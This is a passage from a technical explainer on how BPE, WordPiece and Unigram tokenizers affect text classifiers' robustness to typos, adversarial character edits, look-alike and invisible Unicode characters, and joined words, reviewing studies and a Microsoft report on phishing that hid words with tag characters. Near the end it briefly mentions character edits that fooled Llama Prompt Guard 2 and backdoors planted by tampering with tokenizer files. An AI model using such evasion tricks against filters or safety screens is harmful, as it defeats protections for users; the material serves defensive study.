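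*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fine-tuned model can lose most of its accuracy when only the segmentation changes. Steger, Li and colleagues used standard segmentation to fine-tune a Llama model with about one billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about the letters in words. The model answered 94.0% correctly, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 points when the same questions were segmented at random. It fell to 6.1% when they searched for the segmentations most likely to cause errors.

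A classifier fine-tuned on one segmentation is in a similar position, but there are two reasons to expect smaller losses. First, how words are split matters far more for answering questions about letters than for detecting spam. Second, an outsider writing to a support desk can change the text but can't directly choose its segmentation, because the tokenizer does that.

English results may also overstate robustness. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the random re-cutting test on six tasks in 27 languages, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its performance on average, about twice the loss that Zheng and colleagues measured in English. Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Losses were larger in languages whose words the standard tokenizer already cuts into many pieces.

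## What happens when the same model is trained with different tokenizers?

Researchers can train a separate copy of the model with each tokenizer, so that no copy is handicapped by being tested on a kind of token it didn't see in training. If the copies share their architecture, data and training schedule, the tokenizer is the only systematic difference between them.

Training the same model with different tokenizers can show that the tokenizer matters without showing that the algorithm does. Tokenizers can also differ in vocabulary size, the text the vocabulary was learned from, normalization and pre-tokenization. An experiment on the algorithm alone would have to keep all of these the same, as well as the model.

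### Six encoders for the same classifiers

In *RETVec*, Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of small classifier from scratch with each of six ways of turning text into vectors, and kept everything else the same. The classifiers were an LSTM, which processes a text token by token and carries information forward from earlier tokens; a convolutional network (CNN), which detects patterns in short runs of neighboring tokens; and BERT-Mini, a four-layer version of BERT.

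Two of the six were subword tokenizers, BPE and SentencePiece. Bursztein and colleagues don't say which algorithm they used in SentencePiece, but the library's default is Unigram, so they probably compared BPE with Unigram. Both tokenizers had vocabularies of 32,000 entries in the team's speed test, and presumably in the classifiers too.

The classifiers learned to sort news articles from a collection called AG News into four topics. Three published attack programs (TextBugger, DeepWordBug and Pruthi) then searched for small character edits that would change the label of an article, using the same 1,000 articles each time. These are the averages over the three attacks for BERT-Mini:

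| Encoder | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece | 89.8% | 25.8% | 71.3% |
| BPE | 90.8% | 29.2% | 67.8% |
| Whole words | 89.4% | 32.3% | 63.9% |
| fastText | 92.6% | 40.5% | 56.3% |
| RETVec without its trained part | 93.0% | 50.6% | 45.6% |
| RETVec | 93.7% | 51.7% | 44.8% |

The two subword tokenizers did worst. The whole-word encoder, which splits text at spaces, did slightly better, and so did fastText, which builds a vector for an unknown word from the short letter sequences in it. RETVec, Google's own encoder, did best by a wide margin.

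SentencePiece came last, although in HiddenLayer's tests the Unigram classifiers still flagged every text they had flagged before it was edited. The two results are compatible even if SentencePiece ran Unigram here. Unigram should have an advantage only when an edit leaves the key word intact, and an attack that can change any letter need not do that.

### How RETVec encodes a word

RETVec has no vocabulary. It replaces each character of a word with the character's Unicode number, written as 24 binary digits, and does this for up to 16 characters. A word therefore becomes a row of 16 × 24 = 384 zeros and ones. If empty positions are filled with zeros, the misspellings of "help" differ from the correct word in these numbers of digits:

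| Typed | Digits that differ from "help", of 384 |
|---|---|
| halp | 1 |
| helps | 5 |
| heelp | 8 |
| shelp | 15 |

The character codes for "a" (97) and "e" (101) differ in a single binary digit, so the classifier receives almost the same input for "halp" as for "help". With any of the three subword algorithms, misspelling "help" as "halp" would remove the token "help" completely. A stray letter at the front of a word changes more digits because it shifts all the letters after it by one position.

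A small difference in digits doesn't guarantee a similar meaning. "Held" differs from "help" in only two digits, so the classifier still has to learn which differences matter.

A small network with 230,000 parameters then turns the 384 digits into a vector of 256 numbers. Bursztein and colleagues trained this network on words from 157 languages and their misspellings, so that a word and its misspellings would get similar vectors. This gives RETVec an unfair advantage in the comparison, because the subword tokenizers were not trained on typos.

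The trained part hardly helped BERT-Mini under attack, with attack success rates of 45.6% without it and 44.8% with it. Nearly all of the improvement came from giving the classifier the letters instead of token IDs. The trained part helped more with random typos. When every word in AG News had one, accuracy averaged over the three architectures was 81.2% with the trained part and 68.5% without it. Inserted letters were a particular problem for the version without it, which is consistent with the row for "shelp".

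### The order changes with the network and the attack

BPE's lead over SentencePiece doesn't hold everywhere. The attack success rates for each combination are:

| Classifier | Attack | SentencePiece | BPE | RETVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | TextBugger | 99.1% | 96.3% | 74.2% |
| LSTM | DeepWordBug | 99.1% | 96.3% | 74.2% |
| LSTM | Pruthi | 24.6% | 16.8% | 11.9% |
| CNN | TextBugger | 96.8% | 64.4% | 62.5% |
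| CNN | DeepWordBug | 96.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% |
| CNN | Pruthi | 20.0% | 39.4% | 15.3% |
| BERT-Mini | TextBugger | 96.9% | 91.0% | 67.9% |
| BERT-Mini | DeepWordBug | 95.9% | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| BERT-Mini | Pruthi | 21.2% | 13.9% | 9.7% |

BPE has the lower rate in seven of the nine rows. SentencePiece does better for the CNN under the Pruthi attack and for BERT-Mini under DeepWordBug. The first two rows may contain a copying error, because the LSTM's results for TextBugger and DeepWordBug are identical to the last decimal for all six encoders. If so, BPE leads in six of eight independent comparisons.

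The CNN with BPE is almost as robust as the CNN with RETVec under TextBugger and DeepWordBug, but under Pruthi it has the highest failure rate of any classifier in the study. DeepWordBug's success rate against BPE is 51.3% with one network and 98.7% with another. This 47.4-point difference is far larger than the 3.5 points between the averages for SentencePiece and BPE with BERT-Mini. The harm caused by a bad segmentation clearly depends on the network that processes it.

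### Random typos give another order

Bursztein and colleagues also added random typos, at most one per word, to the test texts of four datasets. AG News has news topics, Yelp has positive and negative reviews, Amazon has product reviews in six languages, and MASSIVE has short requests in 51 languages that belong to 60 types. Each cell shows the accuracy without typos and then with typos in half of the words, averaged over the three architectures:

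| Dataset | SentencePiece | BPE | RETVec |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.8% → 82.8% | 91.6% → 80.6% | 92.6% → 89.9% |
| Yelp | 93.1% → 81.9% | 93.0% → 83.5% | 92.7% → 89.2% |
| Amazon | 89.6% → 82.6% | 88.9% → 81.8% | 92.9% → 90.6% |
| MASSIVE | 69.0% → 52.7% | 65.5% → 48.6% | 73.2% → 61.8% |

Neither tokenizer is consistently more robust against random typos. On AG News, where BPE was mostly more robust against attacks, SentencePiece is more robust against typos. On Yelp it is the other way round. On Amazon and MASSIVE, SentencePiece scores higher throughout, but it already did so on clean text, and the two tokenizers lose almost the same number of points.

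The MASSIVE results also show how vulnerable short messages are to typos. Requests in MASSIVE average six words, while AG News articles average 45. With typos in 10% of the words, SentencePiece's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 58.5% on MASSIVE but only from 91.8% to 91.0% on AG News. With typos in 20% of the words, its accuracy on MASSIVE was still 58.4%, presumably because a six-word request gets a single typo at either rate. So one typo lowered accuracy by about ten points when there were few other words to rely on. Having 60 possible labels instead of four probably made the drop larger.

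With typos in half of the words, the whole-word encoder reached 86.8% on AG News and 86.7% on Yelp, better than either subword tokenizer. A misspelled word usually isn't in its vocabulary, so the classifier loses the word altogether. The subword tokenizers keep all the letters but split them into unfamiliar fragments, which may mislead a classifier more than a missing word would. The advantage disappeared when every word had a typo, because the whole-word classifier then had almost no recognizable words left.

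### A spam filter at Google

Laboratory attacks may not resemble the edits that real senders make, so Google also tested RETVec on its own email. Bursztein and colleagues replaced SentencePiece with RETVec in a model of the kind used in the company's spam filter and kept everything else constant. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 0.80%, the share of spam caught rose by about 0.51 percentage points. The new version caught 38% of the spam that the old one missed.

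Those two figures imply that the old version missed about 1.3% of spam (0.51 / 0.38 ≈ 1.34). Out of 100,000 spam messages, the number missed would fall from about 1,340 to about 830.

Google's *improving text classification* (2023), a post on the company's security blog, describes the result as a 38% improvement in the spam detection rate. That can't be literally true if the old version already caught almost 99% of spam, because the new rate would exceed 100%. The research paper's account is more plausible. Google also reports a 19.4% lower false-positive rate and an 83% reduction in the model's use of Google's AI chips.

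Google's swap shows that the encoder makes a useful difference in a real filter, but not what effect replacing one subword algorithm with another would have had. Part of the gain may also come from RETVec's training on typos.

RETVec's robustness seems to come with only a small loss of performance on clean text. Bursztein and colleagues trained a full-sized BERT with each encoder and tested it on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The model with SentencePiece averaged 79.6 points and the one with RETVec averaged 79.1. BERT's usual training has the model predict missing tokens from a vocabulary. RETVec doesn't have one, so the team had to limit the predictions to the 100,000 most frequent words. They did not find a good way to use RETVec in models that generate text, so it doesn't help people who build classifiers on large language models.

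### Fourteen language models that differ only in their tokenizer

Altıntaş and colleagues compared far more tokenizers. They trained 14 language models on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. Each model has about one billion parameters, not counting embeddings. If two tokenizers shared a token, its embedding started with the same values in both models.

The test questions are deliberately easy. One begins "The capital of France is" and offers Paris, London, Berlin and Rome. Native speakers wrote altered versions with typos, missing or added accents, the wrong keyboard layout, styled letters and many other changes. The score is the relative drop in accuracy,

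(accuracy on the original questions − accuracy on the altered ones) / accuracy on the original questions.

A model that falls from 95% to 76% has a drop of 0.20. Lower is better, and a negative value means the model did better on the altered questions.

The table gives the average over all 11 categories of change. The last column leaves out the category of styled characters.

| Tokenizer | Algorithm | Vocabulary | Average drop | Without styled characters |
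|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | its own | 32,000 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| XGLM | Unigram | 256,008 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| BLOOM | BPE | 250,680 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| ByT5 | none (single bytes) | 259 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Comma | BPE | 64,000 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| mBERT | WordPiece | 110,000 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | BPE | 200,000 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | BPE | 50,257 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Phi-3 | BPE | 32,064 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
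| Gemma-2 | BPE or Unigram | 256,128 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-3 | BPE | 151,646 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.2 | BPE | 128,256 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Aya | BPE | 255,029 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Tekken | BPE | 130,000 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

It is unclear whether Gemma-2's tokenizer should count as Unigram or BPE, because Google's paper on the model describes it as Unigram but the Hugging Face version runs BPE. If it counts as Unigram, the two Unigram tokenizers are at 0.22 and 0.26, almost as far apart as the best and worst BPE tokenizers.

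The nine tokenizers known to use BPE have averages from 0.22 to 0.27. The only WordPiece tokenizer and the only tokenizer known to use Unigram both fall within that range, so these averages are not evidence that any of the three algorithms is more robust than the others.

Some of the gaps are also too small to mean much. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama-3.2 model three times with different random starting values, and its average drop was 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. The 0.02 gap between XGLM and mBERT is smaller than the variation between these runs, which all used the same tokenizer. They found most of their reported differences statistically significant, but their tests account for variation between questions, not between training runs.

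### Why the Unigram model looks good

XGLM ranks near the top because of one category, questions containing styled characters such as circled or double-struck letters. Its drop in that category was 0.11, while every other model's was at least 0.51, and mBERT's was 0.61.

Altıntaş and colleagues attribute this to NFKC, a standard normalization procedure that XGLM uses to replace many styled characters with plain ones before Unigram splits the text. A BPE or WordPiece tokenizer with the same normalization should get the same benefit. Without this category, XGLM falls from joint second to the lower half of the table, behind mBERT.

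The English typos are closer to the misspelled support request. XGLM (Unigram) and mBERT (WordPiece) have the same drop, 0.11, while the BPE models range from 0.08 for Llama-3.2 to 0.24 for GPT-4o. The English part of the test has only about 28 examples for each kind of change, so one question changes the drop by about 0.04. Even so, the spread among BPE tokenizers is much larger than any gap between algorithms.

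The misspelling "doctro" shows how much BPE tokenizers can disagree:

| Tokenizer | Algorithm | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | WordPiece | doc / ##tro |
| Comma | BPE | doc / tro |
| GPT-2, GPT-4o, Tekken, Aya | BPE | doct / ro |
| Llama-3.2 | BPE | do / ct / ro |

Comma's BPE tokenizer makes the same split as mBERT's WordPiece tokenizer and a different one from the other BPE tokenizers. In this case, the tokenizers' training texts and merge lists matter more than the choice of algorithm.

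### What TokenMonster does differently

Only TokenMonster's result is clearly outside the range of the others. Its vocabulary is small and learned only from English, yet it has the smallest drop in most categories in other languages. Its algorithm looks ahead and can revise an earlier choice, which WordPiece can't do.

Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that TokenMonster's consistency matters most. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it, and Gemma-2 also has separate tokens for "hello" and "Hello". TokenMonster unifies such variants, so a word keeps the same token in more situations. This would address cases where a recovered word has the wrong word-boundary marker. However, the team didn't test this explanation by changing that property alone.

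TokenMonster's model was also the weakest on the original questions, with 76% accuracy against 86% for XGLM. Applying the average drops to these figures gives rough accuracies on the altered questions of 63% for TokenMonster and 67% for XGLM. TokenMonster may therefore have given more wrong answers than XGLM, even though its accuracy fell the least. When choosing a model, accuracy on altered text matters as well as the size of the drop.

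ByT5 treats every byte as a token, so a misspelling can't split a familiar subword into unfamiliar pieces. Its drop on English spelling and grammar errors was 0.04, the smallest of all the models, compared with 0.10 for XGLM and 0.11 for mBERT. On styled letters its drop was 0.53, only slightly better than most other models, because a styled letter is made of completely different bytes from the plain one. ByT5 also uses 4.4 tokens per English word, compared with 1.2 for XGLM.

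### Larger models and longer training

Altıntaş and colleagues base their conclusion that the tokenizer matters more than model size on three models with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer:

| Parameters | Average drop | English noise | Noise in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 billion | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 7 billion | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The average hardly changes with model size, but it combines very different problems. The largest model loses about half as much as the smallest on "noise", which covers typos, missing letters, scanning errors and spacing mistakes. Size therefore seems to help with the kind of error that matters most here. It does not help with styled letters, where the drop is between 0.57 and 0.60 at all three sizes.

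Published models show a similar pattern. Qwen3-8B-Base has an average drop of 0.11, compared with 0.26 for the Qwen-3 model in the table, which uses the same tokenizer. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the 14 tokenizers. Qwen3-8B-Base also did slightly better on English noise than on the original questions. Gemma-2-9B has an average drop of 0.13, compared with 0.26 for the one-billion-parameter model that uses the same tokenizer.

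These published models are bigger, and their developers trained them for much longer on different data, so the comparison can't show which change helped. The improvement is large for noise in English, where the average drop is 0.06 for the published models and 0.15 for the 14 controlled ones, though Altıntaş and colleagues call the improvements modest. Tao and colleagues name the training objective as the deciding factor for their embedding models.

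Relative drops can mislead here too. The published model with the lowest average drop, 0.09, is a small version of XGLM that answered only half of the original questions correctly. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so its accuracy could fall only about 25 points before reaching chance.

Another possible cause is the amount of text each model saw. All 14 had the same budget of tokens, but some tokenizers fit more text into a token. ByT5's model got through 100 gigabytes of text and XGLM's through 477. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore retrained four models on identical text:

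| Tokenizer | Same number of tokens | Same text |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Qwen-3 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The average over these models stays about the same, which the team takes as confirmation that the amount of text isn't responsible. But Comma's lead disappears, and the four tokenizers are within 0.02 of each other. The apparent differences in robustness among these four may be mostly chance.

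Altıntaş and colleagues warn that existing tokenizers differ in too many ways to attribute the results to the algorithm or any other single property. They chose existing tokenizers because developers use them, and left it to others to vary one property at a time.

### The three algorithms trained on the same text

An older experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the algorithm. In *A Vocabulary-Free Multilingual Neural Tokenizer for End-to-End Task Learning*, Islam, Aguilar and colleagues (2022) trained BPE, WordPiece and Unigram tokenizers on Wikipedia, each with a vocabulary of 30,000 entries. They then trained the same LSTM classifier from scratch with each tokenizer to decide how two English sentences relate, for example whether the second follows from the first.

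Islam and colleagues added typos and misspellings to as many as 70% of the words in the test sentences. All three classifiers lost accuracy as the share of misspelled words grew. They don't discuss which classifier lost the least, since they were interested in a tokenizer of their own.

Their results on clean text show why a ranking at one vocabulary size would need caution anyway:

| Algorithm | 30,000 entries | 70,000 entries |
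|---|---|---|
| BPE | 57.85% | 59.94% |
| Unigram | 58.65% | 58.01% |
| WordPiece | 58.65% | 58.33% |

BPE has the lowest accuracy with the smaller vocabulary and the highest with the larger one. *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025), which compares BPE and Unigram on text classification and other tasks, found instead that BPE did best with small vocabularies and Unigram with large ones. Neither result supports a general ranking of the algorithms.

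The algorithm can make a large difference in some languages, even on clean text. Islam and colleagues repeated the experiment with multilingual tokenizers of 120,000 entries. In English, the three algorithms were within 0.4 points of each other. In Thai, Unigram reached 56.09%, BPE 51.32% and WordPiece 43.26%. Thai is written without spaces between words, so pre-tokenization makes few splits and the segmentation rule decides most of the token boundaries. That would explain why the choice of algorithm matters so much more in Thai, although Islam and colleagues attribute the gap to uneven vocabularies that break words of less common languages into too many pieces.

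Some of their examples show what typos do to Unigram's segmentation in English:

| Correct spelling | Segmentation | Misspelling | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| improving | improv / ing | improbing | imp / robin / g |
| timeline | timeline | timlline | t / i / m / l / line |
| biotechnology | biotechnolog / y | bitechnology | b / i / t / echnology |
| swimming | s / w / imming | swiming | swim / ing |

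Changing one letter of "improving" gives "improbing", which contains the unrelated word "robin". In the last row, though, the misspelling is split into better subwords than the correct word.

### Cutting without a fixed vocabulary

Islam and colleagues built their own tokenizer, which helps to locate the problem. It is a small network that reads a word letter by letter and marks where each piece begins. They first trained it to imitate a Unigram tokenizer, leaving out words that Unigram had split mostly into single letters. It builds a vector for each piece from the piece's letters instead of looking one up. "Workshop" and the misspelling "worksops" both stay whole, and their vectors can be similar even if the classifier has never seen the misspelling.

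This classifier did better on misspelled text than all three subword versions, including the one with the Unigram tokenizer it had imitated. The team then gave the new tokenizer a fixed vocabulary. It still made the same kind of cuts, but any piece missing from the vocabulary became the unknown token, and accuracy again fell as the number of misspelled words rose.

This suggests that splitting words better isn't enough if the classifier can't use unfamiliar pieces. RETVec's results also suggest this, since most of its advantage under attack came from giving the classifier the letters. BPE, WordPiece and Unigram all rely on a fixed vocabulary, so replacing one with another doesn't fix that weakness. However, the version with a vocabulary had an extra handicap because it lost missing pieces entirely, whereas BPE, WordPiece and Unigram can usually fall back on smaller ones.

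### How many training runs would settle it?

A clean test of the algorithm would train all three tokenizers on the same text, with the same vocabulary size, normalization and pre-tokenization. It would then train the same classifier several times with each tokenizer, because the differences may be small. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) cites an experiment by Land that compared tokenizers over 20 random seeds. Models using Unigram and its relatives consistently predicted text better than those using BPE, measured in bits per byte, but task scores were too noisy to distinguish most of the methods.

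The three Llama-3.2 runs give a rough idea of how many would be needed. Their average drops have a standard deviation of about 0.015. If two algorithms really differed by 0.02, as XGLM and mBERT appear to, the standard error of the difference with n runs each would be

0.015 × √(2/n).

n has to be at least 5 for the gap to be twice that size. A team would need about nine runs per algorithm to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. That would take a lot of compute for language models with a billion parameters, which took three to five days each on a machine with eight GPUs, but little for a classifier the size of BERT-Mini.

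## Which weaknesses do all three algorithms share?

BPE, WordPiece and Unigram can only split the string they receive. If someone replaces a letter in a key word with a different character that looks the same, the string no longer contains that word, and none of the three can recover it. Missing spaces and rare key words also cause problems for all three.

### Letters that only look right

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often has different numbers for characters that people can't tell apart. The Latin "e" is 101 and the Cyrillic "е" is 1077, but most fonts draw them identically. Unicode also contains styled letters, such as an "h" in a circle, and invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, which marks where a long word may break across lines.

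These characters can get into a text by accident. Altıntaş and colleagues included swaps of Latin and Cyrillic letters among the changes that real users might make, and text copied from a web page can contain invisible characters.

Suppose the toy tokenizer gets "help" with one such change, does no normalization, and has none of the new characters in its vocabulary:

| Change to "help" | WordPiece | BPE and Unigram | BPE and Unigram with byte fallback |
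|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic "е" | unknown | h / unknown / lp | h / D0 / B5 / lp |
| Circled "h" | unknown | unknown / e / lp | E2 / 93 / 97 / e / lp |
| Zero-width space after "he" | unknown | he / unknown / lp | he / E2 / 80 / 8B / lp |

WordPiece loses the most information when a word contains a character missing from the vocabulary, because it replaces the whole word with the unknown token. "Help" and "thanks" would both become that token if each contained such a character, so the classifier couldn't use the word to distinguish a request for help from a thank-you note.

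Unknown tokens also cause losses in ordinary text. Altıntaş and colleagues mention that T5's tokenizer can't represent curly braces, which makes T5 models poorly suited to many programming languages.

Byte fallback replaces an unknown character with the one to four bytes that computers use to store it. The Cyrillic "е" becomes the two bytes D0 and B5, so no information is lost. But "help" written with this letter still doesn't produce the token "help", and a classifier trained on English has probably seen very few words spelled this way. The byte D0 is not very informative either, because dozens of other Cyrillic letters start with it.

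Byte-level BPE merges bytes into longer tokens, so a common Cyrillic letter may get a token of its own. Some merges join part of one character to part of the next. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) cites a count of 874 tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that cross character boundaries. Changing one character can therefore also change the token that holds part of its neighbor.

### What NFKC repairs and what it leaves

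Unicode lists a plain equivalent for many special characters. NFKC, the normalization that protected XGLM from most of the damage done by styled letters, replaces each of these characters with its equivalent:

| Character | After NFKC |
|---|---|
| Circled "h" | h |
| Full-width "h", used in East Asian text | h |
| No-break space | ordinary space |
| Superscript 2 | 2 |
| Cyrillic "е" | unchanged |
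| Zero-width space | unchanged |

With NFKC, the circled "h" becomes an ordinary one, and all three algorithms return "help" as a single token. NFKC doesn't repair every styled letter, because Unicode lists no plain equivalent for some of them. It can also remove a real difference by changing "5²" to "52", which would matter for mathematics but hardly for sorting complaints.

NFKC does not convert the Cyrillic "е" to the Latin "e" because it is a separate letter used in Russian. Unicode publishes a list of characters that people may confuse. A filter can use this list to repair words that mix two alphabets, but applying it to all text would damage genuine Russian.

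Another step is needed to delete invisible characters. Replacing the zero-width space with an ordinary space would not be enough, because the classifier would then get "he" and "lp" as two words. Deletion also causes problems in some languages, such as Persian, which uses an invisible character called the zero-width non-joiner in its normal spelling.

BERT's standard preprocessing deletes invisible formatting characters but doesn't apply NFKC, so it would recover "help" from the third row of the first table but not from the second row. Developers could use both steps with any of the three algorithms.

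Adding these steps to a trained classifier is also much safer than replacing its tokenizer. Ordinary English messages contain few of the affected characters, so most would keep the same tokens.

### Invisible characters in phishing mail

Microsoft (2026) reported in September that one phishing campaign had used invisible characters on a very large scale. The senders put Unicode tag characters, a mostly retired set that many programs don't display, inside common financial words so that filters looking for those words would miss them. Microsoft's researchers found the campaign with a search rule for tag characters that they had written to catch emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. The phishing emails contained no such instructions.

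The rule matched about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. The daily count peaked at 2.37 million on February 26. The campaign nearly stopped on weekends, and its use of the characters fell sharply after May 15. About 96% of the matched messages came from finance-themed domains, with offers such as business loans and lines of credit.

Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) had already described a steady rise in the same trick with two other invisible characters, the soft hyphen and the word joiner.

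According to the new report, such a character may affect a classifier by causing the tokenizer to split the word around it or produce rare or unknown tokens. If normalization deletes the character first, the tokenizer gets the normal word. Microsoft presents these as possibilities and reports no test of a particular tokenizer.

Other layers of Microsoft's email protection, which didn't depend on detecting the tag characters, flagged more than 99% of the messages. These layers check the reputation of senders and links, verify where a message came from, and run machine-learning classifiers. The system can also take a picture of a message and extract the text from it, which leaves out the invisible characters.

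That is reassuring about the whole system, but it is weak evidence about text classifiers, because Microsoft doesn't report how many messages the classifiers would have caught alone. Microsoft is also describing its own product. The campaign shows that someone thought the trick was worth trying millions of times, but it doesn't show that the trick worked. If slightly less than 1% of the messages got through on the busiest day, that would still be more than 20,000 emails.

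ActiveCampaign, the marketing platform that relayed most of the emails, tested invisible characters on its own moderation system and told Microsoft that they didn't change the system's verdicts.

The characters can even make phishing easier to detect, because ordinary mail rarely contains them. The first version of Microsoft's rule flagged some harmless messages, all of which contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, which are built from tag characters. After the researchers excluded those emojis, most of the remaining matches in normal traffic came from email-security systems and researchers' own tests. Microsoft recommends both deleting the characters before analyzing the text and treating their presence as a warning sign, which requires a filter to record them before deleting them.

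### When two words run together

A missing space can create a different problem, because the end of one word and the start of the next may form another vocabulary entry. Suppose a customer writes "needshelp", and the toy vocabulary now also contains "need" (probability 0.01) and "needs" (0.001). The BPE tokenizer learned the merges for these two words after the four in merge order A.

| Algorithm | "needshelp" |
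|---|---|
| WordPiece | needs / help |
| BPE, merge order A | need / she / lp |
| Unigram | needs / help |

When the space in "needs help" is missing, BPE merges letters from both words into "she" before it can form "needs", so it can't produce the token "help". WordPiece takes "needs" because it is the longest match. Unigram chooses needs/help over need/s/help because the product of its token probabilities is higher (0.00001 versus 0.000005).

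WordPiece and Unigram can also split joined words in the wrong place. *Tokenization Matters!*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), includes the examples "drivenothing" and "movestable". If all the words involved are in the vocabulary, WordPiece takes "driven" from "drivenothing" and is left with "othing". It correctly splits "movestable" into "moves" and "table", but Unigram will choose "move" and "stable" if the product of their probabilities is higher. A human reader would use the rest of the sentence to decide, but none of the three algorithms does.

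In 2024, Wang and colleagues used such joins to test large language models. They wrote 44 Chinese and 14 English questions by hand, each built around a string that tokenizers were likely to split in the wrong place. Chinese has no spaces between words, so they could use normal sentences, but for English they had to leave out spaces.

They also generated Chinese questions automatically. They searched the vocabulary of the language model Qwen-7B for pairs of words that form a third word where they meet, and found about 1.76 million. GPT-4 wrote sentences and questions for 8,000 of these pairs. The team kept 894 after automatic filtering and 231 after checking them by hand. The table shows the share of wrong answers for some of the models:

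| Model | Chinese, by hand | English, by hand | Chinese, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.0% | 57.1% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% | 64.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen-7B | 90.9% | not tested | 80.1% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 79.5% | not tested | 40.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | not tested | 92.9% | not tested |
| Llama-3-70B | not tested | 64.3% | not tested |

These rates are high partly by design. The automatic filter kept a question only if the unintended word appeared in both a model's segmentation and its answer, so the test consists largely of questions that a model had already answered wrongly. Wang and colleagues didn't ask the same questions in a form that tokenizers would split correctly, so it is unclear how many errors the segmentation caused. The English results are especially noisy. Llama-3-70B got 64.3% wrong when the team ran it locally and 42.9% wrong through an online service, a difference of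 three questions.

The two Qwen models are the most informative comparison because they share a Chinese vocabulary. The larger model made half as many errors on the automatic questions. Wang and colleagues found that, on the questions only the larger model got right, both models had received the same wrong segmentation. A better model can therefore often work out what a wrongly segmented sentence means.

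### Languages without spaces

*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current tokenizers on Chinese Wikipedia and found that between 14% and 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token. A larger Chinese vocabulary did not prevent this. Llama 3's tokenizer has about 4,300 Chinese tokens and Hunyuan's has about 45,000, but their rates were 24.5% and 24.9%.

English mostly avoids this problem because pre-tokenization splits the text at spaces. Xu and colleagues warn that English could lose this protection with newer tokenizers that let tokens span several words.

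German uses spaces but also joins words into long compounds. "Eigelb" (egg yolk) consists of "Ei" (egg) and "gelb" (yellow), but one tokenizer splits it into E/igel/b, and "Igel" is German for hedgehog. In German text, the share of misplaced boundaries ranged from 3% to 38%, depending on the tokenizer.

Xu and colleagues had language models repeat a sentence after giving them the beginning of the answer. When the beginning stopped at the end of a token, Qwen3-32B continued a Chinese sentence correctly 93.9% of the time. When it stopped at the end of a word but in the middle of a token, accuracy fell to 15.4%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more precisely which token sequences their tokenizer can produce, so they assign almost no probability to the correct continuation.

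Classifiers are probably much less affected, because they read a finished text and don't have to continue it from the middle of a token. When Zheng and colleagues split Chinese test questions into single characters, Qwen-2.5-7B's score fell only from 77.8 to 74.2 on a broad knowledge test and from 78.8 to 76.8 on school mathematics. This model could read unusual segmentations quite well, though models like it have trouble writing them. A small classifier may not read them as well.

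Most of the tokenizers in the study by Xu and colleagues use BPE, so the results don't show which algorithm handles Chinese best.

### Rare key words

All three algorithms split rare words more often than common ones. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that language models generally do better on texts in which the tokenizer splits no words. But such texts contain mostly common words and may be easier, so splitting may not cause the difference.

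Under Unigram, a stray letter can split a rare key word even if the word has its own token, as happened to "help" in "shelp" when the token's probability was too low. Suppose an internet provider's classifier relies on the word "modem", which was rare in the tokenizer's training text. Fine-tuning the classifier on the provider's own mail can't fix the problem, even if half the messages mention a modem, because it changes the network's weights but not the token probabilities, which were set when the tokenizer was trained.

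Schulz and colleagues never fooled a Unigram classifier with their own edits, but they mention an earlier report that character changes caused Llama Prompt Guard 2 to misclassify inputs. That model, from Meta, uses Unigram and screens prompts for attacks.

An attacker can also tamper with the tokenizer file. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can change a model's output without any retraining, whether the tokenizer uses BPE, WordPiece or Unigram.

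## How can a classifier be made less dependent on one segmentation?

In ordinary training, a classifier sees "help" as the same single token every time and never as he/lp. If a typo later produces the piece "lp", the network looks up an embedding that it has barely trained. Builders can show the classifier other segmentations, change the kind of token it reads, repair the text first, or ask more than one classifier. These remedies differ a lot in price:

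| Remedy | What needs training | Extra cost in use |
|---|---|---|
| Varied segmentations | The classifier, and ideally the model under it | None |
| Spaces as separate tokens | Tokenizer, model and classifier | None, or about 60% more tokens |
| Characters or bytes | Model and classifier | Four to five times as many tokens |
| Misspelled training text | The classifier | None |
| Spelling correction | Nothing in the classifier | A second program |
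| Several classifiers | At least one more classifier | One more run for each |

### Drawing a new segmentation each time

Kudo proposed the first of these remedies under the name subword regularization. Each time a text comes up in training, the Unigram tokenizer draws one of its segmentations at random. The chance of drawing segmentation x is

P(x)^α / (the sum of P(x′)^α over all segmentations x′).

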